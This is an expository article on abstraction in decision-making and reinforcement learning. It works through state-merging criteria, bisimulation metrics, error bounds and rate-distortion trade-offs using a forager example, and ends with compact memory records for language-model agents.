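# Abstraction for control: what a simplified model can safely leave out, and when it misleads

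## Detail, summary and control: the basic terms

In the theory of decision and control, abstraction means acting on a simplified description of a situation instead of the full one. A driver approaching a junction watches the traffic light, the other cars and anyone on the crossing, and ignores number plates and the leaves on the trees. Every agent (anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses among actions, such as a person, an animal or a robot) has to simplify like this, because the full description is too big to collect and would take too long to use. The theory is about which details an agent can leave out without doing any worse, and the problems caused by leaving out the wrong ones.

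Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in machines and living things, attributed the problem to the size of the system. Once a system is large enough, either the recording channels cannot carry all the information about it or the observer cannot handle what they carry. Ashby's remedy is to give up on knowing the whole system and look for partial knowledge that is complete within itself and "sufficient for his ultimate practical purpose". For example, a child learning to ride a bicycle needs to know only that pushing on the pedals makes the wheels go round, even though the connection ultimately depends on forces between the atoms of the metal.

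### Three uses of a summary

This knowledge is enough for riding a bicycle, but it would not help explain why a crank snapped. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summary quantities for answering a particular set of queries about a system. An abstraction is therefore good or bad only relative to those queries. The frictionless plane of school physics is a standard example. Every real plane has friction, but the model still predicts well how fast a smooth, heavy block slides down a polished ramp, though it is useless for predicting how warm the ramp gets.

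To measure how far an abstraction falls short, Millidge compares two sets of answers. One comes from the real system. The other comes from a stand-in about which one assumes nothing beyond what the summary records (technically, the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the summary). For a box of gas about which one knows nothing except the size of the box, the stand-in has molecules spread evenly through it. The loss is then

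L = Σ p(Q) · D[Q(real system) ‖ Q(stand-in)],

where p(Q) is the weight on query Q and D measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Programmers have a saying that all abstractions leak, and L is the leakiness. At zero, nobody could answer the queries any better by going back to the details. A query whose answer never varies makes every abstraction perfect, which shows how much hangs on the list of queries, and somebody has to supply that list from outside the theory. The weights matter too. Since L is an average, an abstraction can fail badly on a rare query and hardly move the score.

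Three kinds of query matter most to an agent: what it will observe next, which action it should take, and what mechanism produces what it observes. These are easy to confuse, because a summary that answers one well tends to look like a general understanding of what it summarizes.

A summary that predicts well can still lead to bad choices. Suppose a camera films a street with two parking spaces that look alike and always will, one open to all and the other for permit holders. A summary that merges the two spaces predicts the camera's pictures just as well, but it will cost a driver a fine, which comes by post and never appears on camera. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, a preprint on how artificial agents represent their surroundings, states as a general proposition that two situations can give identical forecasts of future observations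 and still differ in what the agent stands to gain from an action. Just as often, a summary supports good choices but leaves out most of the scene. A driver who retains only "red, so stop" can drive well but could not redraw the street.

Predicting well or choosing well does not establish the mechanism. A sailor can use a barometer to foresee storms, but forcing the needle up will not calm the sea, and a logbook of needle readings and weather, however long, cannot establish that by itself. Kim also includes this as a proposition, restating a standard result from causal inference that passive observation does not determine what would happen under a different action without added assumptions or experiments.

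Prediction and choice need not compete if an agent keeps an exact probability for every possible detailed situation, given everything it has seen and done, and knows the true rules by which situations change, produce observations and yield rewards. According to the standard theory that Kim cites, such an agent has all it needs for both. Prediction and choice can compete when the agent has to work with less than this, as it does outside toy problems.

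### States, actions and value

Most of the theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that use rewards to learn how to act. The definitions below follow Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), with everyday examples added.

A *detailed state* is a full description of the situation at the finest level the model allows. In chess, it is the position of every piece, plus a few facts such as whose turn it is. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent, such as a legal move. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, representing how desirable the immediate result is, such as a day's wages for a day's work. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. For example, a policy might be to take the bus if it is raining and walk otherwise.

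The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Somebody who sees no difference between 90 pounds now and 100 pounds next year has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. At that rate a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. The *value* of a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect from there under a given policy, with later rewards discounted:

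r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A training course can have a high value even though it pays nothing this month. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a recursion that later arguments rely on heavily.

This framework rests on two assumptions. The first is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so earlier history does not help predict them. Problems with this property are called Markov decision processes. The second is that a single running total of reward can express whatever the agent is trying to do. Abel treats the second as a working hypothesis and says it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment than is possible in a computer science thesis.

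An *abstraction* is a map that sends many detailed states to one abstract state, together with the model built on the abstract states. Postcodes provide such a map for addresses, since many addresses share one postcode. Abel gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. If the hallway is a grid N squares wide and M squares long, it has N × M detailed states. Moving sideways brings the agent no closer to the exit, so the agent can ignore its sideways position and keep only M states.

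An agent whose policy runs on abstract states has to follow the same rule in all the detailed states merged into the same abstract state. When merged states lead to different places, the abstract model also has to average over them. The average needs weights for how much each detailed state counts, so two modellers with the same map and different weights will get different models.

Summaries also differ in size, which is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Telling four equally likely cases apart takes two bits.

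The last two terms concern causes. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside rather than observing its value. Lighting a stove intervenes on a room's temperature, while reading a thermometer only observes it. A *mechanism*, on the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation in return, and certain gases absorb the infrared, so heat enters more easily than it leaves.

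Philosophers have proposed many stricter definitions. James Woodward's matters most for control. It requires a model of a mechanism to show how the output would change if someone manipulated the parts. A table of past temperatures could support a decent forecast for next July, but predicting the effect of doubling carbon dioxide requires a model that represents the gases in the atmosphere and the radiation they absorb.

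### Changes that make no difference, and changes that call for a matching one

A quantity or relation is *invariant* under a change if it stays the same when that change takes place, so a claim of invariance needs to specify the change. In the hallway, the best action is invariant under a shift to the left or right, but not under moving the exit to a side wall. Woodward also calls the regularities that govern the parts of a mechanism invariant, meaning that they still hold when somebody intervenes.

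*Equivariance* means that a change in the situation calls for a matching change in the action. Someone balancing a broom upright on one palm moves the hand left when the broom tips left and right when it tips right. If g swaps left and right, s is a state and π is the policy, then π is equivariant when π(g·s) = g·π(s) and invariant when π(g·s) = π(s).

An agent can ignore a detail if its policy is invariant to it. If the policy is equivariant, the agent has less to learn because a single rule covers both sides, but it still has to notice which way the broom is falling. By symmetry, a broom leaning five degrees left has exactly the same value as one leaning five degrees right. An agent that merged these two states because their values match would make the same movement in both, and would drop the broom about half the time.

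### Where the idea comes from

Ashby worked out the effect of merging states in a five-state machine, in which a leads to e, b to itself, c to a, d to b, and e to itself. An observer who cannot tell a from d, or b from e, sees only three states and can predict them perfectly. State c always leads to the pair a-or-d, which always leads to the pair b-or-e, which never changes. Another observer lumps together a, b and c, and finds that the lump sometimes persists and sometimes changes to another state, for no visible reason. This observer would naturally look for finer distinctions.

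Only some ways of merging states leave a machine that still behaves like a machine. The possible simplifications range from keeping every state distinct to merging them all, and we can say only that the fully merged version persists. Ashby also concluded that a statement can be true of one simplification and false of another simplification of the same system, which applies to scientific description in general.

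Kemeny and Snell (1976) extended the question to systems that change at random in *Finite Markov Chains*, a textbook first published in 1960. In a Markov chain, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. A nice day is always followed by rain or snow, with equal probability. After either rain or snow, the chance of a nice day is one in four. Somebody who cares only about good and bad weather can therefore merge rain with snow and forecast just as well as before. Merging nice days with snowy ones fails, because the chance of rain the next day is one half after a nice day and one quarter after snow.

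None of these examples involves choosing actions. Later work on decision problems added actions and rewards. Abel traces this work from Fox and Whitt, who established the first principles of how merging states affects value, to Dean and Givan, who developed an algorithm for grouping states with similar rewards and transitions, and then to Li and colleagues, who ordered the main kinds of state abstraction from strict to permissive.

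### The forager and the bush

A small decision problem illustrates these terms. A forager faces a bush that is either full or stripped, with leaves that are either green or red, which makes four detailed states. Leaf colour affects neither the rewards nor what happens to the bush. The forager can choose between two actions, which have the following results.

| State of the bush | Nibble | Harvest and go home |
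|---|---|---|
| Full (green or red) | Reward 1; the bush is now stripped | Reward 1.5; the episode ends |
| Stripped (green or red) | Reward 0; the bush stays stripped | Reward 0.1; the episode ends |

An episode is one run of the problem from start to finish, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The forager could track both features, only whether the bush is full, only its colour, or neither. If the four states are equally likely, tracking both takes two bits, and dropping either one saves a bit. Someone painting a picture of the bush would drop colour last. None of these summaries can show whether watering a stripped bush would bring the berries back, because that depends on how the plant grows, which the table doesn't cover.

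## When two situations can be treated as one

The forager can ignore leaf colour because it changes nothing. Most differences between situations change something, if only slightly, so an agent needs a test for which states to merge to make its problem smaller. Researchers had proposed many tests by 2006, when Li, Walsh and Littman sorted them into five kinds, ordered from strict to loose. A strict test is safe but leaves many states separate. Looser tests make the problem smaller, but the loosest of the five can lead to bad decisions, as it does in the forager's problem.

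All but the strictest test rely on *action values*. The action value of nibbling at a full bush, for example, is the reward for one nibble plus the discounted value of what follows under some policy. The *optimal* action value, written Q*, is the action value when the agent does as well as possible afterwards. After a nibble, the best the forager can do is harvest the stripped bush for 0.1, so Q* is 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09.

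### Five tests for merging

The strictest test is *bisimulation*. Two states pass if every action gives the same reward in both and the same chance of reaching each group of merged states. The test uses groups because the individual next states can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, nibbling a green bush may leave a stripped green bush, and nibbling a red bush may leave a stripped red bush. This difference is fine as long as the two stripped bushes are in the same group.

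A less strict test than bisimulation treats two states as one if each action has the same value in both under every policy. Suppose one state pays 90 pounds now, another pays 100 pounds in a year, and nothing the agent does affects either payment. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 90 pounds under any policy, so they pass the test. Bisimulation would keep them apart because their immediate rewards differ.

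An even looser criterion requires only that the two situations have equal optimal action values. Suppose one door leads to a room with 100 pounds on a table. Another leads to a room with two open boxes, one holding 100 pounds and one empty, and the visitor may take only one. Going through either door is worth 100 pounds to someone who then chooses the best option, but going through the second is worth nothing to someone whose policy is to take the empty box.

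An agent can also merge states that share only their best action and the value of that action. For example, suppose turning left at either of two road junctions gets a driver home in ten minutes, while turning right takes fifteen minutes from one junction and an hour from the other. A driver who always turns left can ignore that difference.

The loosest test requires only that the same action is best in both states, no matter how much their values differ. Abel formally defines all five tests and reports Li, Walsh and Littman's theorem that if a merging passes one test, it also passes every looser one.

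An agent can use merged states for planning or for learning. A planner has a model of the merged problem and computes the best policy for it. A learner may have no model. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the learner keeps an estimate of each action's value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Markov decision processes), by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists what each test guarantees.

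| What merged states share | Planning with the merged model | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of reaching each group | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
| Optimal action values | Finds a best policy | Settles on a best policy |
| Best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Estimates may never settle, but the action they favour is still best |
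| Best action only | Can find a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

Learning is a problem in the fourth row because suboptimal actions can have different values in merged states. The agent's estimate for such an action blends these values according to how often it visits each state, and those frequencies change as it learns. The estimates settle if the agent keeps its behaviour fixed while learning.

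Walsh and colleagues illustrate three of the tests with an agent moving around a small grid. The state includes the agent's coordinates, X and Y, plus a colour and a counter that each have d possible settings. On any turn, the agent can advance the counter, for a penalty of 1, or the colour, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Merging states by optimal action values removes the counter but keeps the colour, because the penalty for advancing the colour depends on its current setting. Merging by best action and value removes the colour too, so the number of states, which originally grew with d², no longer depends on d. Merging by best action alone keeps only X, and a planner that uses the result on a new grid gets a suboptimal policy.

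The looser tests are less practical because checking whether two states share optimal action values requires knowing those values, which means having already solved the problem. Bisimulation requires only the rewards and transitions. Walsh and colleagues admit that their approach takes a daunting amount of computation, but justify it by reusing the results. Their method solves a sample of related problems, notes which features of the state mattered in any of them, and ignores the other features in new problems. They prove that the guarantees in the table still hold if the sample is large, and warn that the method could ignore a feature that matters if the sample is small or a new problem is unusual.

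### The forager's mistake

The forager's problem is small enough to solve by hand. These are the optimal action values:

| State of the bush | Nibble | Harvest and go home |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 | 1.5 |
| Stripped | 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |

States that differ only in leaf colour pass the bisimulation test, so the forager can ignore colour and keep two states, full and stripped. These two pass the loosest test because harvesting is the best action in both. They fail all the other tests because harvesting is worth 1.5 in the full state and only 0.1 in the stripped state.

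Suppose the forager merges them anyway, giving each a weight of one half. The merged model has one state, "bush". Harvesting it pays 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.8. Nibbling pays 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and leaves the forager where it was, in front of a bush. According to this model, nibbling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5,

which is far more than 0.8. The planner therefore nibbles. From a full bush, it actually gets 1 on the first nibble and nothing ever again, when it could have had 1.5. From a stripped bush it gets nothing instead of 0.1.

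Merging full and stripped bushes into one state hides the fact that a bush rewards nibbling only once. Nibbling actually strips a full bush, but in the model it leaves an average bush unchanged, so the berries never run out.

Choosing the weights more carefully would hardly help, because nibbling looks better than harvesting whenever the weight on the full bush is above about 1.2%. Learning from experience has the same problem. If every episode starts at a full bush and the forager decides each move by tossing a coin, it will meet full and stripped bushes equally often on average. The weights are then again one half, and Q-learning settles on the same values of 5 and 0.8. Impatience would help, because with a discount factor below 0.375, endless nibbling is worth less than 0.8 even in the merged model, and the forager harvests.

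The merged states could still express the right policy, because "always harvest" takes the same action whether the bush is full or stripped. Abel lists a value loss of zero for merging by best action alone, but also reports that such merging does not always preserve the optimal policy. Both can be true because his loss measures the best policy that the merged states can express, and a planner may not find that policy. He notes that being able to express a good policy is necessary for learning one but not sufficient. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly, may still work. A forager that tried "always nibble" and "always harvest" on real full bushes would get returns of 1 and 1.5 and choose correctly.

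The forager's error came from a reward that the model repeats forever, but merging states by best action can also fail without any repetition. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows this with two states and an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the poor state, action A gives a reward of 1/6 and action B gives nothing. In the rich state, A gives 1 and B gives 1/2. A is better in both states, but it always leads to the poor state, while B leads to either with equal chance. An agent that always chooses A therefore averages 1/6, and one that always chooses B averages 1/4. A planner that merges the two states and compares these averages picks B. A patient agent could have a good reason to pick B here, but Hutter says other examples work for any discount factor. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A surgeon can have better results than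 a colleague on both easy and hard operations and still have a worse overall record, because she takes more of the hard ones.

Requiring the merged states to have equal value as well prevents both failures. If every state in a group is worth 10 to an agent that acts well, then no action in any of them is worth more than 10. No weighted average of their values can exceed 10 either, so a bad action can't look better than the best one, whatever the weights.

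### Matching actions as well as states

These tests all compare actions with the same name, such as left with left. The broom leaning left and the broom leaning right therefore fail every test, so an agent would have to solve the two mirror images separately.

Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this by means of *MDP homomorphisms*, which build on the older theory of finite-state machines. A homomorphism consists of a map for states and a map for actions, and the map for actions can vary from state to state. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, writes the pair as

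f(s, a) = (f_S(s), f_A(s, a)),

where s is the detailed state and a the action. After this translation, rewards and the chances of reaching each group must agree, just as in bisimulation. For the broom, f_S turns "five degrees left" and "five degrees right" into "five degrees off", and f_A turns "move left" in one case and "move right" in the other into "move towards the lean". An agent can solve the smaller problem, find that it should move towards the lean, and translate that back into a real movement of the hand.

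Treating mirror-image states as one roughly halves the number of states to solve for, but only works if the rewards are symmetric too. If moving right hurt a sore wrist, the two sides would have different rewards. Rosas gives another example from walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left foot is planted and the left leg when the right foot is planted.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, every action takes one step. *SMDP Homomorphisms*, by Ravindran and Barto, extends the idea of treating two situations as one to semi-Markov problems, where actions can take different amounts of time. An agent could then treat "walk to the door" as one action regardless of how far away the door is.

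### Merging states that are only nearly alike

Outside textbook examples, two states rarely match exactly. A second bush might give the same reward as the first but have slightly different odds of surviving a nibble. Any exact test based on the model would treat the two bushes as different, even if the odds differed by one in a million, so it helps to have a measure of how different two states are.

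The *bisimulation metric*, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced in 2004, provides one. For states s and t,

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a).

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. W is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two probability distributions over next states. If each distribution were a pile of sand spread over the possible next states, W would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. That distance is also measured by d, so the definition refers to itself. One can compute d by starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing.

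For a full and a stripped bush, the rewards from nibbling differ by |1 − 0| = 1, and the rewards from harvesting differ by |1.5 − 0.1| = 1.4. Neither action adds any later difference, because nibbling leaves both bushes stripped and harvesting ends both episodes. The distance is the larger of the two numbers, 1.4, which equals the true gap in value, 1.5 − 0.1. A green and a red bush in the same condition are at distance zero because they pass the bisimulation test, and states that pass it are always at distance zero.

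The distance is never smaller than the gap in optimal value, but it can be larger. Suppose a hardy bush gives the same rewards as an ordinary full one but has a one-in-ten chance of still being full after a nibble. Harvesting is identical for the two bushes. After a nibble, a tenth of the probability has to move the distance of 1.4 between "stripped" and "full", so d = 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.126. Yet both bushes have an optimal value of exactly 1.5, because a sensible forager harvests either one without nibbling it first. The distance is larger than the gap in value because the metric takes account of every action, including those that a good policy never uses. By default, the metric also compares actions by name. Rosas instead compares each action with its closest match in the other state, which can bring a left-leaning and a right-leaning broom to distance zero.

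It remains to be seen how much reward an agent loses by acting on merged states that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved limits on this loss for four kinds of similarity. The simplest applies when the merged states' optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. An agent that follows the best policy of the merged model then loses at most

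2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof first bounds the error in each action value. Merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent may overrate one action by this much and underrate another by as much, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can make such a choice at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

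With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 200 times ε. For the ordinary and the hardy bush, ε is 0.126 and the limit is about 25, even though merging them loses no reward. The guarantee is therefore most useful when ε is tiny or the agent doesn't look far ahead. With γ at 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total, and the limit reaches 20 when ε is only 0.025.

Merging states whose rewards and transition chances differ by at most ε looks like a more cautious approach, but its guarantee is much weaker. Here the limit is

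2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where N is the number of detailed states. Small errors in the chance of reaching each of many groups can add up to a large error in value. For a hundred states and a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is about 1.5 million times ε.

The two remaining kinds of similarity compare the proportions between action values instead of the values themselves. One divides each action value by the sum for that state. By this measure a full and a stripped bush are almost the same, because nibbling accounts for 42% of the total in one and 47% in the other. Abel and colleagues get a guarantee only by assuming that the difference between the totals is at most a fixed multiple of ε. The totals for the two bushes are 2.59 and 0.19, so the multiple would have to be about 45. Without this assumption, an agent could merge states that call for the same action but have very different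 values, as the forager did.

Abel and colleagues also merged states by optimal action values in five simulated problems, with a discount factor of 0.95. One of these, Upworld, is much like the hallway, a grid ten squares high and four wide with the reward at the top. Its 40 states shrink to 10 with no loss of value. In another problem, with 100 states and randomly chosen transitions, no two states matched exactly. As ε increased, the number of states and the value both fell smoothly, which the researchers attribute to the many nearly optimal policies in such a problem.

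Taxi, a problem with 626 states in which a driver picks up passengers and delivers them, behaved differently. Little changed until ε reached about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, some states merged without lowering the value, but beyond that the value dropped sharply. The paper's explanation is that the reward depends on reaching a goal. If merging removes a distinction the driver needs to deliver the passenger, the driver gets no reward. In a task like this, a negligible loss so far is poor evidence that a little more merging will be safe.

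In all of these experiments, the researchers solved the full problem before merging states, so the results show how much merging a problem allows, but not whether an agent could find the groups while learning. Approximate groups are also awkward to form, because state 1 can be within ε of state 2, and state 2 within ε of state 3, while states 1 and 3 are too far apart to merge. The grouping then depends on which pair is merged first, so Abel and colleagues randomised the order. Dividing action values into fixed intervals and merging the states that fall into the same intervals avoids this problem, but separates some states whose values are close but on either side of a boundary. According to Abel's survey, Even-Dar and Mansour proved that finding the smallest possible set of groups is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem.

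### Good decisions from a model with wrong forecasts

Hutter proved that a merged model's decisions can be trusted even if the model doesn't properly predict its own next state. His example merges four detailed states into two groups, and actions affect neither the rewards nor the transitions. One state in the lower group gives no reward and always leads to the upper group. The other gives a reward of about 0.24 but leads to the upper group only half the time. The extra reward exactly offsets the lower chance of reaching the upper group, so with a discount factor of 0.9, both states have a value of about 4.74.

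Bisimulation does not allow this merger. The odds for the next step depend on which of the two states in the lower group the system is in, so knowing only the group is not enough to give the right odds. Earlier history may help to tell the two states apart, so the merged process is not Markov. Averaging can still produce an ordinary Markov model of the two groups. Its forecasts are wrong for each detailed state, but it gives every state its exact value.

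Hutter's general theorems also cover the choice of actions. If the optimal action values within each group agree to within ε, the best policy of the averaged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², the same bound that Abel and colleagues give. This holds for any weights and any environment, including one where the agent's whole history matters and the agent merges histories instead of states. When states share their best action and its exact value, the averaged model again gives the right policy. Hutter left open how large the loss can be when states share their best action but their values are only close.

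One consequence is that some small model exists for any environment at all. To come within ε′ of the best possible value, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent needs at most

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^(number of actions)

abstract states, however complicated the world is. "Small" is relative here. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε′ of 1, the formula gives nine million. Building the model also requires the optimal action values, and Hutter concedes that anyone who had those would have no use for it. He sees the practical value in searching for a good summary: an agent that compares candidate summaries doesn't have to reject the ones whose merged process isn't Markov. He also suggests that his results may explain why methods designed for Markov problems often work on problems that aren't. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) takes up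 the same possibility for merging that matches actions too, since dropping the Markov requirement can make the merged problem much smaller.

All of this assumes the agent already has the right averages, but a learning agent has to estimate them while seeing only merged states. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, point out that theorists had guarantees for learning a model and for merging states, but not for doing both at once. Similarly, Abel points out that an earlier proof on learning with merged states assumes the agent interacts with the merged problem itself, whereas a real agent interacts with the detailed world and sees only the merged states.

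Merging histories can reduce an infinite problem to a few states. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the children's game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The player never sees its position, and hears only "warm" after a move towards the hidden goal and "cold" after a move away from it. There are infinitely many positions and possible histories of moves and replies, but to reach the goal in close to the shortest time, the player only has to sort its history into one of eight states, one for each direction of travel. A player that has practised within three steps of the goal can use the same eight states from much further away. If it treated every history as a separate state, it would keep meeting new ones in which it had not learned what to do.

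## The price of detail for machines and people

Even when a detail improves an agent's decisions, the agent needs resources to observe it, remember it and include it in planning. Rate-distortion theory, which grew out of Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, gives a way to weigh those resources against the harm of leaving the detail out.

### Bits kept and value lost

Saving a photograph at a lower quality setting is a familiar case of this trade. The file takes fewer bits, and the picture that comes back is slightly worse. More generally, a code turns a situation x into a short summary, and whoever uses the summary gets back a stand-in, x̃. A measure of loss, d(x, x̃), gives the harm done by having x̃ instead of x. The *rate* is the number of bits the summary keeps about x, and the *distortion* is the average loss. In the notation of Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State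 Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, the best summary is the one that minimises

I(X; X̃) + β · E[d(X, X̃)].

Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits of uncertainty about the situation that the summary removes, and E stands for an average. The weight β is the number of bits worth using to avoid one unit of loss. If β is zero, the best summary is blank. As β grows, the best summary includes finer details. Trying every value of β traces a curve that gives the fewest bits possible for each level of loss.

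The purpose of the summary affects this formula only through d. Two people who face the same situations and the same penalty per bit will still keep different details if they measure loss differently. This is easy to check with the forager's four equally likely states.

| What counts as loss | Bits needed for no loss | Best use of a single bit |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the wrong state | 2 | Fullness or leaf colour, equally good |
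| Error in the predicted value | 1 | Fullness |
| Reward lost by acting badly | 0 | None needed |

Suppose the forager can write down the answer to one yes-or-no question and must later say which of the four states the bush was in. If the note gives the colour, the forager has to guess whether the bush was full, and if it gives the fullness, the forager has to guess the colour. Either guess is right half the time, so the two notes are equally good by this measure.

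If the forager has to state the bush's value instead, a note about fullness gives the exact answer, 1.5 or 0.1. With only a note about colour, or no note at all, the forager could guess 0.8 and would be off by 0.7 every time. Noting fullness is therefore worth the bit it uses when 0.7 × β is more than 1, so when β is above about 1.4. Noting colour isn't worth a bit at any β, because it doesn't reduce the error.

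In the third row, a forager that already knows to harvest needs no bits, because harvesting is always the best action. A forager that still has to work out what to do needs the bit for fullness, because if it plans without distinguishing full bushes from stripped ones, it will nibble forever. The same task can therefore require less detail to carry out than to plan.

### Defining loss by what the summary should predict

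It is often hard to write down d. How bad is it, for instance, to confuse one photograph of a face with another? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, avoid the question by naming a second variable, Y, that the summary should help to predict. For photographs of faces, Y could be the person's name. For the sounds of speech, it could be the words. The best summary then minimises

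I(X; X̃) − β · I(X̃; Y),

which rewards it for information about Y and charges it for all the information it keeps.

The statistics now determine the measure of loss, which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between two sets of odds for Y, one given the full detail and the other given only the summary. This divergence is zero when the two sets are the same and grows as they differ more. Two photographs of one person in different light give the same odds for the name, so merging them loses no information about it. If the summary has to keep everything the detail reveals about Y, then, as *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2020) explains, the best summary is a minimal sufficient statistic. For someone estimating how biased a coin is from a hundred tosses, this is the number of heads, and the order of the tosses can be left out.

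The forager should keep fullness if Y is the value of the bush, colour if Y is the leaf colour, and nothing if Y is the best action, because the best action never varies. Somebody still has to choose Y, just as somebody has to supply the list of queries in Millidge's theory of abstraction.

The divergence also doesn't reflect how much each lost detail matters. Suppose a driver knows two equally quick ways home and always takes the left one. A summary that leaves out this habit incurs the same kind of penalty as one that leaves out which lane has oncoming traffic, even though only the second omission matters.

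Finding the best trade-off can also be computationally hard. For ordinary rate-distortion problems, the simple Blahut–Arimoto algorithm always converges to the best trade-off. The procedure for the information bottleneck converges only to a local optimum, meaning a summary that small changes can't improve, though a very different one might be better. Abel and colleagues report that finding the best answer to a closely related problem is NP-hard.

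### Copying an expert with fewer states

Abel and colleagues apply these ideas to *apprenticeship learning*, in which an agent watches an expert and tries to do as well. They ask how few abstract states the agent can get by with. Ideally it would minimise

(number of abstract states) + β × (the expert's value − the agent's value),

but they know of no efficient way to do so. They therefore minimise a substitute in which Y is the expert's action. The substitute replaces the number of abstract states with their *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record which one the agent is in, and replaces the lost value with the divergence between the expert's choices and the agent's. They prove that a function of the substitute is never smaller than the original quantity, so driving the substitute down also limits the original. The limit is loose, and the part that concerns value becomes empty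 once the average divergence reaches one half.

Their algorithm starts by assigning each detailed state to an abstract state at random, and then repeats three steps:

1. Move each detailed state to the abstract state with the highest score, where the score is log(share of time spent in the abstract state) − β × (divergence between the expert's choices in the detailed state and the choices made in the abstract one).
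2. Recalculate how much time the expert spends in each abstract state.
3. Set the policy of each abstract state to the average of the expert's choices in its members, giving more weight to the members the expert visits more.

The algorithm stops when a round changes almost nothing. The first part of the score favours abstract states that are already used often, so they gain members while rarely used ones empty out. The second part keeps a detailed state out of any abstract state whose behaviour differs too much from the expert's. A higher β strengthens this second effect and leaves more abstract states in use.

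Abel and colleagues tested the algorithm on Four Rooms, a standard problem in which an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid, divided by walls into four rooms, from the bottom left corner to a reward of 1 at the top right. They ran it 500 times with β between 0 and 4. When β was 0, it usually merged all the states into one, and the resulting policy earned about 0.45 less than the expert. Two abstract states were enough for a policy almost as good as the expert's. The loss disappeared once β reached about 1, and one grouping had four abstract states, which corresponded roughly to directions of travel, such as "move up here" and "move right here". Much higher values of β produced as many as nine states without improving the policy, because a higher β puts less weight on merging.

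They also adapted the method to the video game Breakout, where the full state is four consecutive screens and the summary is 25 numbers. Screens reconstructed from the summary were poor when β was low, but showed the paddle's position and the shape of the remaining bricks when it was high. The agent never played as well as the expert, and the researchers suspect that 25 numbers were too few.

These experiments had an expert to copy and measured how good a policy the merged states could express. Abel and colleagues left open whether the merged states make learning easier. For the forager, a single merged state is enough to copy an expert who always harvests, but not to plan. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) similarly argues that a summary trained on an expert's actions can represent only the policies it was trained on and is no use for planning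 new tasks. It instead trains the summary to predict action values.

### What a language-model agent has to remember

An agent built on a language model usually has no summary at all. At each step the program around it hands the model a transcript of everything it has seen and done so far, and the transcript keeps growing. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, looked for short records that could replace the transcript. They measured length in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, and maximised

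(success rate) − λ × (average number of tokens per step),

with λ set at 0.0005. At that price, 100 tokens are worth five percentage points of success. They also required the agent to keep at least 90% of the success rate it had with the full transcript, so that it could not buy brevity with failure.

Measuring loss by the agent's success is less strict than measuring it by how well the agent matches the expert's actions. Many household tasks can be done in several ways, and an agent that searches the cupboards in a different order can succeed just as well. Chittepu and colleagues prove that any record detailed enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour to within some tolerance also preserves its success to within the same tolerance, but the reverse does not hold. The shortest record that preserves success is therefore never longer than the shortest one that preserves behaviour, and may be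 much shorter.

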